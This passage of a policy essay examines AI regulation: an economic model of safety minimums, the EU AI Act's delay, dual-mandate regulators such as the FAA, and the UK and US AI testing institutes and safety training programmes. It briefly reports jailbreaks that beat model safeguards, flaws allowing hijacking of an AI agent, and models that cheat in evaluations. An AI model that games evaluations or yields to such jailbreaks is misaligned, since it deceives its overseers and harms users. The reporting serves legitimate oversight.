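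That drop is small, but the same formulas give a much larger one if the minimum is 0.38. The generalist still earns slightly more by doing nothing, and the product's safety ends up at 0.38, about a quarter lower than with no rule. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect. Bargaining doesn't help the specialist either. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit under the 0.49 rule, the generalist takes about 88% of the revenue and the specialist's profit falls to zero. They prove that for every split in which both companies get a share, some weak rule of this kind backfires.

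Rules on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, a third more than before. The companies could not achieve this by themselves, because once the generalist had built to 0.5, the specialist would earn more, 0.3125, by stopping at 0.75. That would leave the generalist with 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement, so it would not build to 0.5. A legal minimum makes the specialist's promise believable, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms openly call for regulation.

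The companies gain only up to a point, and their profits are highest when the final level is 1. With minimums of 0.75 and 1.5, they earn the same as they did with no rules, and anything stricter leaves them worse off. If AI could badly hurt people outside the market, the public might reasonably want a level of 2, but an advocate who had promised only to help the industry would have no argument for that level, which illustrates the framing claim.

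The model assumes that buyers pay for safety, which is what the Commission had to show. It also leaves out rival companies and accidents, and its numbers are illustrations rather than estimates. It shows that a well-placed rule can help the companies that obey it, but evidence is needed to tell whether the AI Act is such a rule.

### What happened to other regulated industries

The best-known evidence on whether regulation helps industry concerns pollution. In the 1990s the business scholar Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules push companies to innovate, and that the resulting savings can outweigh the cost of complying. *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie et al., 2011) tested this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, with a survey of about 4,200 manufacturing sites in seven rich countries. Sites under stricter policy did more environmental research,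 as Porter predicted, but the gains from that research did not make up for the policy's direct harm to business performance.

Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) used about 1.2 million yearly observations of American factories between 1972 and 1993. They compared polluting plants in counties with stricter air-quality rules to plants that weren't subject to them. The rules cut productivity by about 2.6%, or 4.8% after correcting for price changes and plant closures. But Berman and Bui (2001) found that oil refineries around Los Angeles became more productive while under some of the strictest air rules in the country, and that refineries elsewhere did not.

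On balance, these studies count against the strong form of Porter's claim. They are an imperfect guide to AI, however, because drivers buying fuel don't care how clean the refinery was, while the Commission's argument was about buyers who care about what is being regulated but cannot check it themselves.

Restaurants come closer to that situation. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C, so customers did pay for safety once they could see it. Hygiene scores improved too. Later researchers cast doubt on the paper's finding that fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning, but that doesn't affect the revenue result. However, a letter in a window is much easier to understand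 than a conformity assessment for software that screens job applicants, and an inspector can recognize a dirty kitchen more easily than a flaw in that software.

Europe's precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Its supporters also promised that trust would help the digital economy grow. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law came in, and the number of new apps then fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users, but the paper argues that nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so the fall in new apps probably did lasting harm. This before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the law's effects from those of other changes in Google's store.

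In a 2018 working paper, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital in the EU and the United States. In the months after the GDPR took effect, the number of European deals fell by 17.6% and their average size by 39.6%, both relative to American deals. These are short-run figures, and some investors may only have been waiting to see how regulators behaved.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supply their advertising and analytics tools. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors, and the supplier market was 17% more concentrated. This gives some support to the suspicion, shared by left-wing and free-market critics, that regulation can entrench the largest firms.

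None of these studies measured privacy, which the GDPR was mainly meant to protect. People may have gained privacy worth more to them than the lost apps and investment. But the results give little support to the promise that regulation would help the industry grow.

### Do people need to trust AI before they use it?

The White Paper called trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for uptake. Around the time it came out, the Commission was surveying 9,640 companies about their use of AI. The three obstacles the companies named most often were the difficulty of hiring people with the right skills (57%), the cost of buying the technology (52%) and the cost of adapting their operations to it (49%), none of which better public trust would have removed.

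*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. Two-thirds said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, trust had fallen while adoption rose. Around 70% thought AI needed regulation. One partner in the study was KPMG, an accounting firm that sells AI assurance (testing, auditing and certifying AI systems). KPMG has an interest in a finding that people want reassurance about AI, though not in the finding that they use AI without that reassurance.

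The share of EU firms with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply in either year.

Trust may still affect adoption. People who use a chatbot to draft emails may refuse to let one read their X-rays, and the AI Act regulates high-risk uses most heavily. In the survey, trust and use were also correlated across countries, and both were higher in emerging economies than in rich ones. But if the Commission meant that AI would spread slowly until Europe had rules, it was mistaken.

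### Competitiveness becomes the yardstick

In September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force, Mario Draghi published *The Future of European Competitiveness*. Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, wrote it at the request of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. He counted around 100 EU technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and cited the AI Act as an example of rules that burden companies in advance to avert possible risks. A year later he called for a pause in the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until their drawbacks were better understood.

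The European Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). An omnibus is a single law that amends several others. This one was part of a larger package that would also change the GDPR, cookie rules and the Data Act. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the Commission promised savings of €5 billion by 2029.

The proposal moved quickly by EU standards. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start when technical standards were ready, or by a final deadline even if they were not. Parliament replaced this with fixed dates. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to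 the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). National governments approved it later that month. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

| | AI Act of 2024 | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education and policing | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
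| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Rules apply from 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must take measures to ensure it is sufficient | Companies must take measures to support its development |
| Concessions for smaller companies | Small and medium-sized firms | Some extend to somewhat larger firms |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

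The Omnibus also narrows one of the terms used to decide whether an AI system is high-risk, "safety component". A system whose only purpose is convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one just because it is part of a regulated product. The ban on sexual images, by contrast, is broad. It covers any system on the market that could foreseeably produce them, including systems not designed to do so, unless the provider has adequate safeguards.

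In the opening recitals, legislators state that the changes do not reduce the level of protection the AI Act seeks to achieve. That is hard to accept for the next few years, because someone whom a faulty hiring system rejects in 2027 will not have the protection the original Act would have provided, even if the rules that arrive in December are just as strict.

Critics who wanted deregulation thought the changes were too small. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems, concluded in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that Brussels had only gained time.

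The delay also changes which companies the law covers. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so for now Europe regulates the generalist and largely leaves the specialist alone. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, a slightly higher minimum for the generalist alone makes the final product somewhat safer, and the generalist bears the cost. A weak rule for the specialist alone backfires. The Act's duties are too varied for the comparison to prove much, but the Omnibus did not create the arrangement that backfires in the model.

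### Did the framing cause the retreat?

If the framing claim is right, we should expect something like the Omnibus. For years the Commission told companies and governments that rules would make Europe more competitive. It had therefore already conceded that competitiveness was a fair test of the rules when influential people concluded that they were making Europe less competitive. The change to the duty on staff knowledge of AI fits this account well. Legislators softened the duty, explaining that it created a compliance burden, particularly for smaller companies. They described knowledge of AI as a strategic priority and did not claim that workers or the public needed less protection.

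Another, more ordinary reason for the delay was that preparations were behind schedule. The Act's high-risk requirements are general, and companies were supposed to rely on detailed technical standards to show that they had met them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities that would oversee the rules. A government that cared only about safety might well have postponed the rules too, although it might have chosen a shorter delay.

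Political pressure was also strong, including on laws that no one had promoted as good for business. In early 2025 the Commission proposed cutting back a law that makes large companies check their supply chains for human rights abuses and environmental damage. The American government was attacking European technology rules and threatening tariffs over them, and dozens of large European companies had asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by high-risk AI systems. Its sponsors presented it as consumer protection, and in 2025 the state postponed it too.

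The new bans are the best evidence against the framing claim. If years of talk about competitiveness had led legislators to judge AI rules only by their effect on growth, they would hardly have added bans to a law meant to cut costs. They justified the bans mainly by the dignity, privacy and safety of the victims. They also said the bans would bring clarity to providers, which suggests that the habit of offering business reasons is ingrained, but this was clearly not why they passed them.

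Politics would therefore probably have caused some delay whatever the Commission had said in 2019. The framing may still have affected how the retreat went. It gave opponents of the Act a standard that its drafters had already endorsed, and it made it hard for the Commission to argue that some rules are worth having even if they cost European companies money. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because no comparable EU law faced the same political pressures in those years without having been promoted as good for business. The closest is the GDPR, which rests on a treaty right to data protection rather than on the internal market, and which the Commission proposed to amend in the same package. But its supporters had promised economic benefits too.

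The Commission lost confidence in its commercial argument before anyone could test it. The high-risk rules were supposed to create the trust that would sell European AI, but they had not yet applied to any product when Draghi called for a pause. Europe's lag in AI predates the rules, so it cannot be evidence against them. According to the White Paper, AI investment in 2016 was about €3.2 billion in Europe and €12.1 billion in North America, two years before the GDPR took effect and eight before the AI Act.

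## Government bodies told both to promote an industry and to check it

The European Commission funds European AI companies and also contains the office that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Governments have often made one body responsible for both promoting and regulating an industry. The United States did so with nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil, and official inquiries later examined the results.

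### Nuclear power, airlines and offshore oil

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors. It directed the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage wide participation in civilian nuclear power and to license reactors. The Act formally gave safety priority, because it told the AEC to promote the industry only as far as national defence and public health allowed.

The AEC nonetheless kept quiet about findings that could have hurt the industry. In 1965 its experts revised an estimate of the damage from a severe reactor accident and concluded that such an accident could affect an area the size of Pennsylvania, but the AEC did not release the work until 1973. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had made "a mockery" of a new environmental law by letting its licensing boards ignore environmental harm unless somebody raised it. The next year the AEC held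 hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor core after a pipe breaks, and some of its own researchers testified that its safety criteria were too lax.

Congress split the AEC in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and the research and promotional work went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, which had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. In 2024 Congress partly reversed this separation by requiring the NRC to write into its mission statement that regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

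A 1958 law directed what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to encourage and foster civil aviation as well as to keep it safe. On 11 May 1996 a fire broke out in the cargo hold of a ValuJet airliner, which crashed in the Florida Everglades and killed all 110 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines, blamed a maintenance contractor, ValuJet and the FAA. In 1988 the board had recommended fire detection and extinguishing systems for such holds, but the FAA had declined to require them, mainly because of the cost. The board concluded that the aircraft would probably not have crashed if the FAA had required them.

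It is hard to say how much of this came from the duty to promote aviation. American safety agencies with no such duty also weigh costs against lives, and one of them might have made the same decision.

Congress responded that October with a section of law headed "Elimination of dual mandate". It made safety the highest priority but changed little else. The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they wanted to address public perceptions of a conflict and did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions. The amended law still directs the FAA to encourage "the development of civil aeronautics".

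The Minerals Management Service, which an interior secretary created by order in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, inspected their rigs and also collected billions of dollars a year in royalties for the government. The law it administered called for "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil, subject to environmental safeguards. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

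A presidential commission concluded that raising revenue had become the agency's dominant objective, and that it lacked staff trained to judge whether a company was drilling safely. The interior department's inspector general had found that nearly a third of the employees in one royalty programme had taken gifts from oil companies, and that an inspector in Louisiana had checked one company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there. These were personal conflicts of interest, which could also have arisen in an agency whose only task was safety.

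The government split the agency into three separate bodies to handle leasing, safety and revenue. In 2016 congressional auditors reported that the safety bureau's later restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

All three histories support the suspicion that a dual mandate weakens oversight, but they don't show how much. Each agency also had other problems, such as staff who hoped to work for the industry or too few experts. The evidence is also selective, because presidents appoint commissions after disasters and rarely to study why an agency did well. Flying in America became far safer between 1958 and 1996, while the FAA had a duty to promote aviation.

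### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA is the best test of whether removing a dual mandate is enough. It had officially been without one for 22 years when a Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed in October 2018. A second crashed in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor caused flight software to push the nose down repeatedly. The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

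The committee's explanation centred on delegation, in which the FAA lets some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf while the manufacturer still pays them. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of respondents perceived possible undue pressure. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the FAA's own engineers. After the first MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the software wasn't fixed. The FAA warned pilots about the problem but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

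A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical, and concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound and worth keeping. Congress had expanded delegation in a law that took effect about three weeks before the first crash.

The MAX shows that deleting a few promotional words was not enough. The deletion may still have helped, since nobody knows how an FAA with the old wording would have behaved. But the FAA still depended on Boeing after 1996. Boeing knew more about its aircraft than the FAA did, and the FAA could not have certified them without Boeing's staff.

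### Britain makes growth part of the job

In March 2023, Britain's Conservative government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability. It created no new regulator, and it held off on new law because heavy requirements might deter innovation. The plan's stated objectives were growth, public trust and British leadership in AI.

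The European Commission had used the same argument about trust to support a binding law. The argument can support either policy because it does not specify how much protection people need before they trust a product. That gives some support to the framing claim, since an advocate who relies on the argument has little to say to a minister who thinks voluntary principles will reassure people just as well.

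Most British regulators also have a growth duty. The Deregulation Act 2015 requires them to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth" when they carry out their functions. This is much weaker than the AEC's mandate, because a regulator has to consider growth but need not pursue it. Official guidance also states that the duty does not excuse companies that break the rules.

Ministers can apply more pressure than the wording of the duty suggests. In January 2025 the Labour government replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority because it wanted a stronger focus on growth. The interim chair, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business. The authority oversees the cloud computing market, where Amazon is one of the two largest suppliers. Gurr may have scrupulously recused himself from such matters, but other regulators presumably noticed why the previous chair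 was replaced.

The government also hopes to make an industry out of checking AI. In 2021 its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation argued that AI assurance could become a large business, citing the example of cyber security, which employed about 43,000 people in Britain and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. In November 2024 the technology department estimated that 524 firms, only 84 of them specialists, already sold AI assurance and added £1.01 billion to the economy. It forecast that the industry's contribution could reach £6.53 billion by 2035.

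The forecast depends mostly on an assumed growth rate. The market would have to grow by about 18.5% a year to get from £1.01 billion to £6.53 billion in 11 years. At 10% a year, it would reach only £2.9 billion. A government roadmap in September 2025 raised the possible total to £18.8 billion, which would require about 30% growth a year from the same starting point. Few young markets have a record long enough to justify any of these rates.

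A larger concern is that the forecast measures how much auditors add to the economy, not how well they audit. An auditor who misses a dangerous fault adds as much as one who finds it, if they charge the same fee. Counting revenue as success gives a government a reason to want more audits, and perhaps rules that require them, but no reason to want strict audits.

### The AI Security Institute and its partners

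Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023. It tests advanced models, usually with the developer's agreement, and has no power to block a release. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse images, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government also wanted it to "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake".

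The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. Meyer (2025) put the two together in the headline *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. This was half right, and the Anthropic agreement had been negotiated by a different part of the technology department, the Sovereign AI unit. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair said it had worked on security from the start. Kyle seems to have been right about the technical programme. In July 2026 the institute was still testing whether AI companies can monitor their own models, and it published findings on models that cheat in evaluations, which is a safety problem by almost any definition.

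The loss of work on bias was real, however, and the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* raised another objection. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, was worried by the UK institute's new partnership with a defence laboratory at a time when large developers were starting to sell their models for military and intelligence work. AI Now believes the models themselves carry serious security risks.

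The agreements give the institute's parent department something close to a dual mandate. In July 2025 Kyle signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered possible investment in British data centres and more sharing of technical information with the institute. Google DeepMind made a similar agreement that December. In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for its public website. The department therefore seeks investment from these companies, buys from one of them and tests the models of all three.

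A minister who receives an alarming test result may therefore risk losing a data centre by acting on it. There is no public evidence that this risk has changed a test result, but the department still has a conflict of interest.

### The American institute changes its name and its tasks

The Biden administration set up its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (May 2024) sets out the institute's goals, and the American National Standards Institute's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) describes the range of risks it covered. In June 2025 the Trump administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)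 and gave it new tasks, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety, spread safe practices and support institutions that work on safety | Serve as the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
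| Foreign AI | No separate goal | Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and track international competition |
| Work abroad | Build a global network of safety institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments |

Opinions differed on how much had changed. Writing in July, Paulo Carvao saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness, and called the new name "no accident" (Carvao, 2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, was less concerned. MacKenzie wrote of "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

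Both had a point. CAISI kept testing models for some of the most serious dangers, and the pro-industry framing was not new, because the U.S. Department of Commerce had already argued in 2024 that "safety fosters innovation". But the task in the final row of the table, protecting American companies from foreign regulators, makes officials advocates for the same companies whose models CAISI's staff are supposed to judge. Lutnick did not want those judgments to be binding. "We're not going to regulate it," he said in remarks quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

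The centre changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI. Its tasks, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are still worded almost exactly as they were in 2025.

### Voluntary testing becomes hard to refuse

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But Anthropic had just revealed Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House began to take more control.

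The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed officials to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

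Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and Anthropic had to withdraw both until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government approved a broad release on 8 July. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finalised the framework in August but did not publish it.

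Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare. He makes the case at greater length in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. In his view, companies that saw what happened to Anthropic would be unwise to refuse a request. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) reached nearly the same conclusion and called it "a licensing system in disguise".

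The description fits the events of June and July well. In one respect the arrangement is worse than licensing, because it lacks the published criteria and the way to appeal that come with a normal licence. Cato noted that the government had reported no expert-led evaluation to justify the export controls. According to CyberScoop, the private-sector reports behind the decision described abilities that older models, including Chinese ones, already had.

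If the industry had simply captured the Commerce Department, the department would hardly have taken a leading company's best products off the market. But the administration had been fighting Anthropic in court since the winter over a defence contract. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could use the same power to punish a critic or favour a company in which he had invested. Without published findings, outsiders can't tell a safety decision from a political one. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that such a scheme was likely to empower both the industry and the White House.

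CAISI had little influence on any of this. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI staff apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the ban, but that the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In April the White House had removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His replacement resigned within months. By November the centre had no permanent leader and its officials had started reporting informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics feared officials might soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

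### What closeness buys

The main defence of these arrangements is that companies will show a friendly body things they would not show a hostile one. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that the administration had no legal authority to make companies submit models for vetting, but could build a voluntary system with the tools CAISI already had. On that view, the government can get access to the models only through cooperation until Congress acts. The access is valuable because, according to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets its staff see what the underlying system can do.

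Early access has made at least one product safer. In September 2025 OpenAI said CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses a computer on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick to hijack the agent could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A regulator that had to go to court for the same access would have been much slower.

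The institutes also need people who understand the models, and many of those people have worked for the companies. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research on OpenAI's models. The offshore oil inspectors show what can happen when a regulator lacks people with the necessary expertise. Hiring people from the companies risks what Kwak called cultural capture, but a regulator that can't follow a developer's explanation will probably accept it anyway.

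This is a good argument for expertise and early access, but a weaker one for depending on the companies' consent. The NRC's inspectors are close to the industry, since they are permanently stationed at every working nuclear plant, yet the plant's owner has no right to send them away. But if a company can withdraw its cooperation after an unwelcome report, the testers have a reason to soften their findings.

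The British institute does appear to have gained from being close to ministers. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer, whose main funder is the AI safety donor Coefficient Giving, reports that the institute has almost six times CAISI's money and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts the institute's funding at eight times CAISI's. The two funding figures are roughly consistent, because Transformer adds $5 million a year from a government loan to CAISI's regular $10 million.

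### Have the institutes embarrassed a developer?

One way to check whether these bodies defer too much to industry is to look for published findings that a developer would have preferred to keep private. Some exist, but more of the sharply critical ones are about Chinese companies.

| Published | Developer | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, British institute | Five models, developers not named | Basic tricks for getting past safeguards ("jailbreaks") worked on all of them |
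| November 2024, both institutes | Anthropic | Publicly known jailbreaks beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most of the American tests |
| September 2025, CAISI | DeepSeek, China | After a common jailbreak, one model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
| July 2026, both institutes | Moonshot AI, China | Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cyber ability |

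The report on Claude is the clearest case of a government body publicly naming a weakness in a leading American product. It softened the criticism by noting that other systems had similar weaknesses, and it came out four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The British institute's findings often reach the public through the developers instead. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, and none that CAISI found. These lists are evidence of real scrutiny by the institute, although a company can choose how its own document describes a problem.

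In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while officials carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI still published two assessments in July, but both were of Chinese models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the Kimi K3 results, and the other assessment covered Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In December NIST was inviting comments on draft guidance from the centre.

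One would expect this pattern from a body whose tasks include tracking competition with China. The pattern appears even in an argument for publishing more. In June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. He praised CAISI for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" and wanted to strengthen America's AI industry, but he did not mention flaws in American models (Budd, 2026).

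CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 found that the model might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other open Chinese models (NIST (2026)). A pure promoter would have had little reason to mention this, so it would be unfair to dismiss the reports as advertising. The DeepSeek figures may also be entirely accurate. But CAISI has published only a few of its evaluations, so readers can't know whether the unpublished ones would make American companies look worse.

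### Moving the centre out of Commerce

Some members of Congress have considered separating the two roles, as Congress did with the AEC. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. According to Transformer, lawmakers have also discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, partly because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and experience with national security. But it also inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power, and it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

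Writing the centre into law would make it harder for a White House to sideline it. Moving it elsewhere in government would do less, just as removing the FAA's mandate to promote aviation did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. Wherever the centre sits, it will depend on developers for early access to their models until the law gives it a right to test them, and its findings will do little for the public until it is required to publish them.

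## Training programmes whose graduates join AI companies

AI companies and the government institutes that test their models compete for the small number of people who understand advanced AI. Several charities train newcomers to work on AI safety and governance, and some of their graduates join the companies.

According to Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Gabriel Wu went through most of the usual stages before joining OpenAI. As a first-year student at Harvard, he received a copy of *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, and joined a weekly group to discuss the subject. He went to a long workshop in California and a winter bootcamp on the inner workings of neural networks, then applied for an internship at a safety non-profit. Several people eventually convinced him to join OpenAI, where he works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the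 goals people intend.

Many others start with a course. BlueDot Impact, which grew out of reading groups in Cambridge, offers online courses of 25 to 40 hours on technical safety, governance and where AI is heading. It has more than 10,000 alumni and gives grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs to work in the field.

Fellowships are more selective. MATS, which focuses on technical research, runs a 12-week programme in Berkeley and London. Each fellow gets $15,000, housing, meals and $12,000 of computing. The mentors include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the companies get an early look at people they might hire. GovAI's three-month governance fellowship received 18,000 applications in 2025 and took 81 fellows.

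80,000 Hours gives career advice and runs a job board. In 2024 some effective altruists urged it to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI, but it kept listing those in safety and security. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains fellows in technology policy and helps them find posts of one or two years in Congress, federal departments and think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*

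Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, has supported all five organisations. Bergal works on its "capacity-building" team, which does what others call field-building and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic.

### Where the graduates go

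The most detailed figures on technical graduates come from a survey MATS ran in 2024, which separated work on alignment from work on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). For governance, GovAI reports on its own alumni, and Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, gives a figure for Horizon in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

| Programme | What graduates do | Basis of the figure |
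|---|---|---|
| MATS (technical), 2024 | 49% employed or interning in alignment, 29% researching it independently, 1.4% in capabilities | Survey of alumni from the first four programmes; 72 replies, a 46% response rate |
| MATS (technical), 2026 | 80% work directly on AI safety or security | Alumni who finished before 2025; no method or response rate given |
| GovAI (governance), 2025 | About 60% have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later | "Recent data" on alumni; no response rate given |
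| Horizon (governance) | All who finished stayed in policy or public service | Undated; no number of fellows given |
| BlueDot (both) | 25% find "impactful roles" within six months | No method or definition given |

None of these figures splits graduates between frontier developers, non-profits, government and universities. The MATS survey puts a safety researcher at Anthropic in the same category as one at a charity. When a reader asked for a figure for the companies alone, MATS replied that it was researching where each of its alumni worked and would publish the results separately. BlueDot has said that hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the British AI Security Institute, but this figure combines two companies with a body that tests their models.

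The 1.4% working on capabilities is one person. MATS first published 7%, then corrected it because some of the people it had counted finished the programme too late or answered after the cut-off. Three alumni of those first programmes eventually reported working on capabilities, and two of them described jobs at Anthropic in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

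More than half of the alumni did not reply to the survey, and those working on capabilities may have been less willing to tell a safety charity. MATS later commented under Bergal's essay that alumni in safety jobs outnumbered those in capabilities jobs eight to one. If 80% work on safety, then about 10% work on capabilities, well above the survey's figure.

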